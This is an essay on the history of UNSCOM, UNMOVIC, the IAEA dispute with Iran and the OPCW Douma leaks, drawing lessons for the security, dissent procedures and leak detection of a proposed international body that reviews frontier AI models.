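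Iraqi officials lied to the inspectors and secretly destroyed evidence, so UNSCOM had good reason to want intelligence. In 1996, with the knowledge of UNSCOM's leaders, its inspectors began using commercial scanners to listen to the Iraqi security forces who were hiding weapons material. The United States learned about Saddam Hussein's inner circle from the same recordings, which one official called "a kind of windfall". By then it was already hard to distinguish helping the inspectors from using them. A White House aide later told Time that "the whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq".

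*U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999) describes a second operation, which UNSCOM's leaders apparently did not know about. The commission had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and at first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations. The American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside that picked up ordinary Iraqi military communications. These communications were useful to American war planners but had little to do with banned weapons.

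US officials told Gellman that they had considered the danger of discrediting international arms control. They went ahead because they thought discovery was unlikely and did not want to depend on a multinational body for access. They reportedly informed the commission's American deputy chairman but neither of the two men who led it.

There were signs that something was wrong before the public learned of the operation from newspapers in 1999. UNSCOM's director of operations, a US Air Force colonel, clashed repeatedly with the system's designer, who told the commission very little about the work. Washington eventually recalled the colonel. UNSCOM technicians detected bursts of radio signals whenever a U-2 flew over, but could not find the source. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed the signals and guessed what they were. Britain intercepted the agent's message and asked the NSA for an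 explanation in May 1997, but did not get one.

Gellman relied on anonymous officials and classified documents, and the US government would neither confirm nor deny the account. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, doubted it because Iraqi technicians had often taken the relay stations apart. His successor, Richard Butler, reportedly said that if it was true, the two of them had been "played for suckers". The report is probably right, since US officials flatly denied in January that they had placed agents on UN teams but would not repeat the denial in March. Vest and Madsen (1999) wrote that other countries, notably France and Russia, had also used inspectors as spies.

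Inspections had already stopped when the story broke. UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British bombing, and Iraq refused to let it return. But the revelations made it much harder to argue that Iraq should readmit the same organisation. The Security Council replaced it with a new commission, UNMOVIC, a year later, and inspectors did not return until November 2002. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq worked on banned missiles while they were away.

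### What the successor changed

UNMOVIC employed its inspectors on UN contracts. Its 270 staff came from 44 countries, only 27 of them were American, and anyone caught spying faced immediate dismissal, the Mail & Guardian reported. UNMOVIC thought the mix of nationalities helped, because Iraq could not accuse every team of having a hidden agenda. By hiring its own staff, however, it gave up the experts whom governments had lent to UNSCOM for free, often their best, and had to train people from scratch.

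UNMOVIC also changed how it handled information. Only the chairman and one office received intelligence from governments, and they sent nothing back. Governments therefore never heard whether their tips had been correct, which may have discouraged some from sending more. UNMOVIC could not tell how much they withheld. It bought commercial satellite pictures to depend less on what governments chose to show it, and it separated the people who planned inspections from those who analysed the results. The two groups then competed for the few experienced inspectors.

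Two weaknesses remained. A member state supplied the encryption for the inspectors' messages. UNMOVIC mainly wanted to keep Iraq from listening, so it accepted that some countries could probably break the encryption. A review body could not accept that risk, because its own members are among those most likely to spy on it. Both commissions also kept poor registries, so some documents were lost or stolen.

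UNMOVIC had less than four months to try out its new system. It carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. Nobody appears to have shown that a government used UNMOVIC to spy, but over so short a time that is weak evidence that the system prevented spying.

An AI review body's closest equivalent of the relay stations would be a monitoring device in a company's data centre. The body should buy these devices itself, in pairs. A state that distrusts the supplier could pick one of each pair at random for its engineers to take apart, and the body would install the other. This doubles the cost and would not reveal a flaw hidden deep inside a chip, but it would make an extra antenna much harder to hide.

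### Iran's accusation against the IAEA

In Iraq, a government secretly used the inspectors. In June 2025, Iran accused the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) itself of working for Israel. TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran* reported, citing an Iranian news agency's intelligence source, that the IAEA had given Israel Iran's confidential letters and the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. Iran said it had learned this from a trove of secret Israeli documents.

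The documents that Iranian media published two days later did not show any of that. Iran International's *Iranian media says alleged document trove points to Israel-IAEA collusion* (2025) describes a 2016 letter in which Israel's ambassador to the agency asked for a meeting, and emails between the ambassador and an academic. A digital security specialist doubted that the documents were genuine, partly because they were screenshots with page numbers in Persian-Arabic script. The Jerusalem Post found only public records and routine diplomacy in them. Iran International is critical of Iran's government and The Jerusalem Post is Israeli, but anyone can check their main point, that a request for a meeting does not prove that someone leaked a secret.

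Iran may still have obtained some real Israeli files. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the material Iran claimed to have seized "seems to refer" to an Israeli nuclear research centre, according to Ynet's *IAEA confirms Iran’s alleged data theft tied to Israeli nuclear research center*. His statement supports the claim of a theft from Israel, but not of a leak from the agency.

The Jerusalem Post (2025) reported in November that Grossi had called the accusation "lies" and said that the nuclear sites Israel attacked that June were well known. This is a good answer about the sites, but it doesn't cover the scientists' names. Outsiders can't rule out that a disloyal employee passed those on, and the agency can't easily prove otherwise.

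The IAEA had made the opposite accusation a few days earlier. In its report of 31 May, it said it had conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained highly confidential agency documents, including questions that inspectors intended to ask. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), who wanted the Security Council to act against Iran, note in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* that the agency did not explain how Iran got them. In its official reply, in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran complained that one paragraph, apparently the one about the documents, used "slanderous language" without proof. It also objected that the agency had relied on intelligence from Israel, an enemy that had attacked Iranian sites and killed Iranian scientists.

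Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and the United States joined in nine days later. According to The National (2025), IAEA chief Grossi told Al Jazeera it was "absolutely absurd" to treat an IAEA report as approval for an attack. In July, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025) reported that an adviser to the speaker of parliament said Grossi could no longer enter the country and accused inspectors of spying.

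Some inspections resumed, and by February 2026 inspectors had visited each undamaged facility at least once, except for an unfinished power plant, according to Newsday. But they have had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025, and nobody outside Iran can account for its highly enriched uranium. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026) reported that inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station in the quarter before the November 2026 board meeting.

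Iran justified the 2025 law by citing its security and the IAEA's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026), so the accusation of leaking was probably not the main reason. In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of further attack. But confidentiality is still part of the dispute. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that Iran complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and insisted that nobody should disclose or misuse what inspectors learn.

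A review body could better answer an accusation of leaking if each state could always read the access log for its own secrets. When a state alleges a leak, an auditor it accepts could check the logs within 30 days while the review continues. If the review had to pause, any host state could stop it just by alleging a leak.

### The leaked documents on Douma

On 7 April 2018, an attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed dozens of people. The OPCW's fact-finding mission concluded in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. The mission had no mandate to say who was responsible. But two gas cylinders lay at the scene. If they had fallen from the air, the Syrian government had almost certainly dropped them, because the rebels had no aircraft.

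Two OPCW inspectors disagreed with parts of this work. Ian Henderson, an engineer who had examined the cylinders in Douma, thought it more likely that someone had placed both by hand. His assessment leaked in May 2019. The other inspector, who had helped write an early draft of the mission's report, complained in a June 2018 email that an edited version overstated the evidence for chlorine, since the samples contained only traces of the relevant compounds. WikiLeaks published the email the next year. According to another leaked document, toxicologists told OPCW staff that the victims' symptoms did not fit chlorine.

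In February 2020, the OPCW published the results of an inquiry, which found that both men had breached their duty of confidentiality. The organisation said that Henderson had not belonged to the fact-finding mission and had lacked much of its evidence, and that the other man had left months before it finished. Director-General Fernando Arias said they were not whistleblowers but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. The inquiry was about the leaks, so it could not settle the argument about the cylinders or the chemistry.

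Critics, including the former director-general José Bustani, believe that managers suppressed inconvenient findings, and want the OPCW to hear the inspectors openly. Defenders point out that the managers dropped the disputed claim about chlorine before publishing an interim report in July 2018, and that outside engineers later supported the final conclusion. In January 2023 a separate OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people whom the team could name. The team had considered and rejected the possibility that somebody staged the scene. Critics reply that this team worked for the same organisation.

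The evidence that the cylinders came from the air is now much stronger than the evidence against it. Even if the OPCW was right about Douma, though, it may have handled the disagreement badly. Its 2019 report did not mention that one of its engineers had reached the opposite conclusion, or explain why he was wrong. Readers first heard about his work from a leak, and Russia, Syria's ally, invited him to address a UN meeting.

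### Recording dissent and protecting whistleblowers

A review body could avoid much of this by giving dissent a fixed route:

1. Anyone who worked on a case may file a dissent, even if managers say they were not formally on the team. The registry dates it and sends a hash to the overseer.
2. The lead reviewer replies in writing within five working days.
3. An expert from outside the team reads both and says whether the evidence named in the dissent would settle the matter.
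4. The dissent and the reply go to all seven governments with the finding.
5. A dissenter who has left may return to a secure room to read how the final report deals with the objection.

The fifth step would have helped the second Douma inspector, who could not see the evidence that the mission collected after he left. The main drawback is that a government could get its nominees to dissent every time. Limiting each dissent to three pages would make this less disruptive but would not prevent it.

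A whistleblower who reports misconduct, such as a manager hiding a test result, needs more protection than someone with a scientific disagreement. Reports should go to the overseer, or to the joint parliamentary committee if the overseer is involved. The whistleblower should not have to copy anything secret. They could give a file's registry number, and the overseer could fetch the file.

The body's immunity would usually keep its staff from suing it in national courts, so the mandate should let them go to an independent tribunal that can order reinstatement. An employer that dismisses someone within two years of their report should have to prove that the report was not the reason. Member states should promise not to prosecute anyone for reporting to the people on the mandate's list of cleared readers.

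Leaking to the press should remain a breach, since a journalist can't protect a hazardous record. But if the overseer hasn't answered a complaint within 60 days, the whistleblower should be free to say publicly that it is pending, without describing it. After any leak, one team should investigate who did it and another whether the claim is true.

### Making misuse easier to detect

The mandate should forbid member states from using findings in weapons or intelligence programmes. If the reviewers discover that the trillion-parameter model can break into the computers that control water pumps, all seven governments need to know so that they can protect their waterworks, but any of them could also use the method against a neighbour. Banning particular agencies from reading the finding would be simple to enforce, but it would exclude some of the best defenders, such as the NSA and Britain's National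 Cyber Security Centre, which is part of an intelligence agency. The ban therefore has to cover how findings are used, which is harder to check.

A ban alone would probably not have stopped the operation in Iraq. The American officials had already weighed the damage to arms control and went ahead because they expected not to be caught. Safeguards that increase the chance of discovery should therefore deter governments more.

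The body could mark each government's copy of a finding by wording it slightly differently. Three sentences with two versions each give eight combinations, enough to identify which of the seven copies leaked. The meaning must stay the same in every copy, or governments will argue over different facts. Two governments that compared their copies could find the differences, and a leaker who paraphrased everything would avoid being identified.

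Two-person access means that nobody can open the weights or a hazardous record alone. It roughly doubles the hours of work, but the risk justifies that for the most dangerous material. The body should assume that it has a spy, because if each of the 42 reviewers in the pool had a 2% chance of secretly working for someone else, the chance that at least one did would be about 57%.

Mixed nationalities matter for the pairs too. If one state controls all six of its nominees and the registry picks pairs at random, about 1.7% of pairs will consist of two people from that state. A rule that partners must come from different states removes this risk, but it helps much less against an alliance. If three allied states control all 18 of their nominees, they control both people in 17.8% of random pairs, and in 14.3% even under the rule. At least one person in each pair should therefore come from outside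 any close alliance among the member states. Such teams will work more slowly, and specialists from states that have few of them will be in constant demand.

The logs need protection as well. If each entry includes a hash of the one before, and all seven governments receive the latest hash every evening, nobody can delete last month's entries unnoticed. An outside auditor should check the logs against the door records twice a year. A spy could also use the logs to work out whom to bribe, so entries should identify reviewers by code, with the list of names kept elsewhere.

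Leaving restrictions to the delegates separates inspection from enforcement, which reduces the reviewers' temptation to shape findings. However, it also gives the people who understand a result best less control over how governments use it, and reviewers can still be blamed, as Grossi was. If a government misquotes a finding to justify sanctions or an attack, the body should publish a correction within a day, even though that will draw it into the dispute.

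Sunset clauses make powers expire unless somebody renews them. Many of UNSCOM's founders expected it to last about a year, but it lasted eight, and its methods became more intrusive. A review body could make permission for any unusual method, such as hidden monitoring, expire after 90 days, in addition to the five-year limit on the whole mandate. Frequent renewals take time and give the host state more chances to bargain, so routine tests should not need them.

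### Whether the body is itself the best target

The most serious objection to a shared review body is that it would gather the world's most dangerous models, and the knowledge of how to misuse them, in one place. By breaking into that body, a thief could get as much as by breaking into many companies. Governments might also be tempted to make the body own the models instead of just reviewing them.

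Supporters can reply that access can be spread out and temporary. If the body reviews ten models a year and keeps a copy of each, it will have 50 after five years, and one break-in could take them all. If it deletes each copy after a 70-day review, it will have about two at a time. If reviewers work at the companies, it will have none, and splitting the keys protects any copy that has to be moved. Separate national reviews may also be less secure than a shared body. If seven national institutes each reviewed the models and each had a 2% chance of a break-in every year, the annual chance of at least one would be about 13%. But a national institute doesn't normally employ citizens of rival states, so its risk from insiders could be lower.

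This reply is convincing for weights, but less so for knowledge. Over five years, the reviewers would learn which of 50 models was most useful for making a pathogen, how to get past its filters and where its owner's security was weak. They would also take their test programs from company to company. In 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in a SolarWinds network software update that about 18,000 customers had installed. A tampered test program could similarly give a thief a way into every company the body visits, which is another reason to inspect the programs and test offline.

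The body could delete descriptions of security weaknesses once the companies have fixed them, and file test results under codes instead of model names. But deleting records destroys evidence that the overseer might need to prove misconduct. A reasonable compromise is to delete the dangerous details on a fixed date and keep the decision, the dissents, the access logs and a hash of each deleted file. If a company or government has kept its own copy of a file, the overseer can use the hash to check that it matches the original, but if nobody has kept one, some questions about an old review will be impossible to answer.
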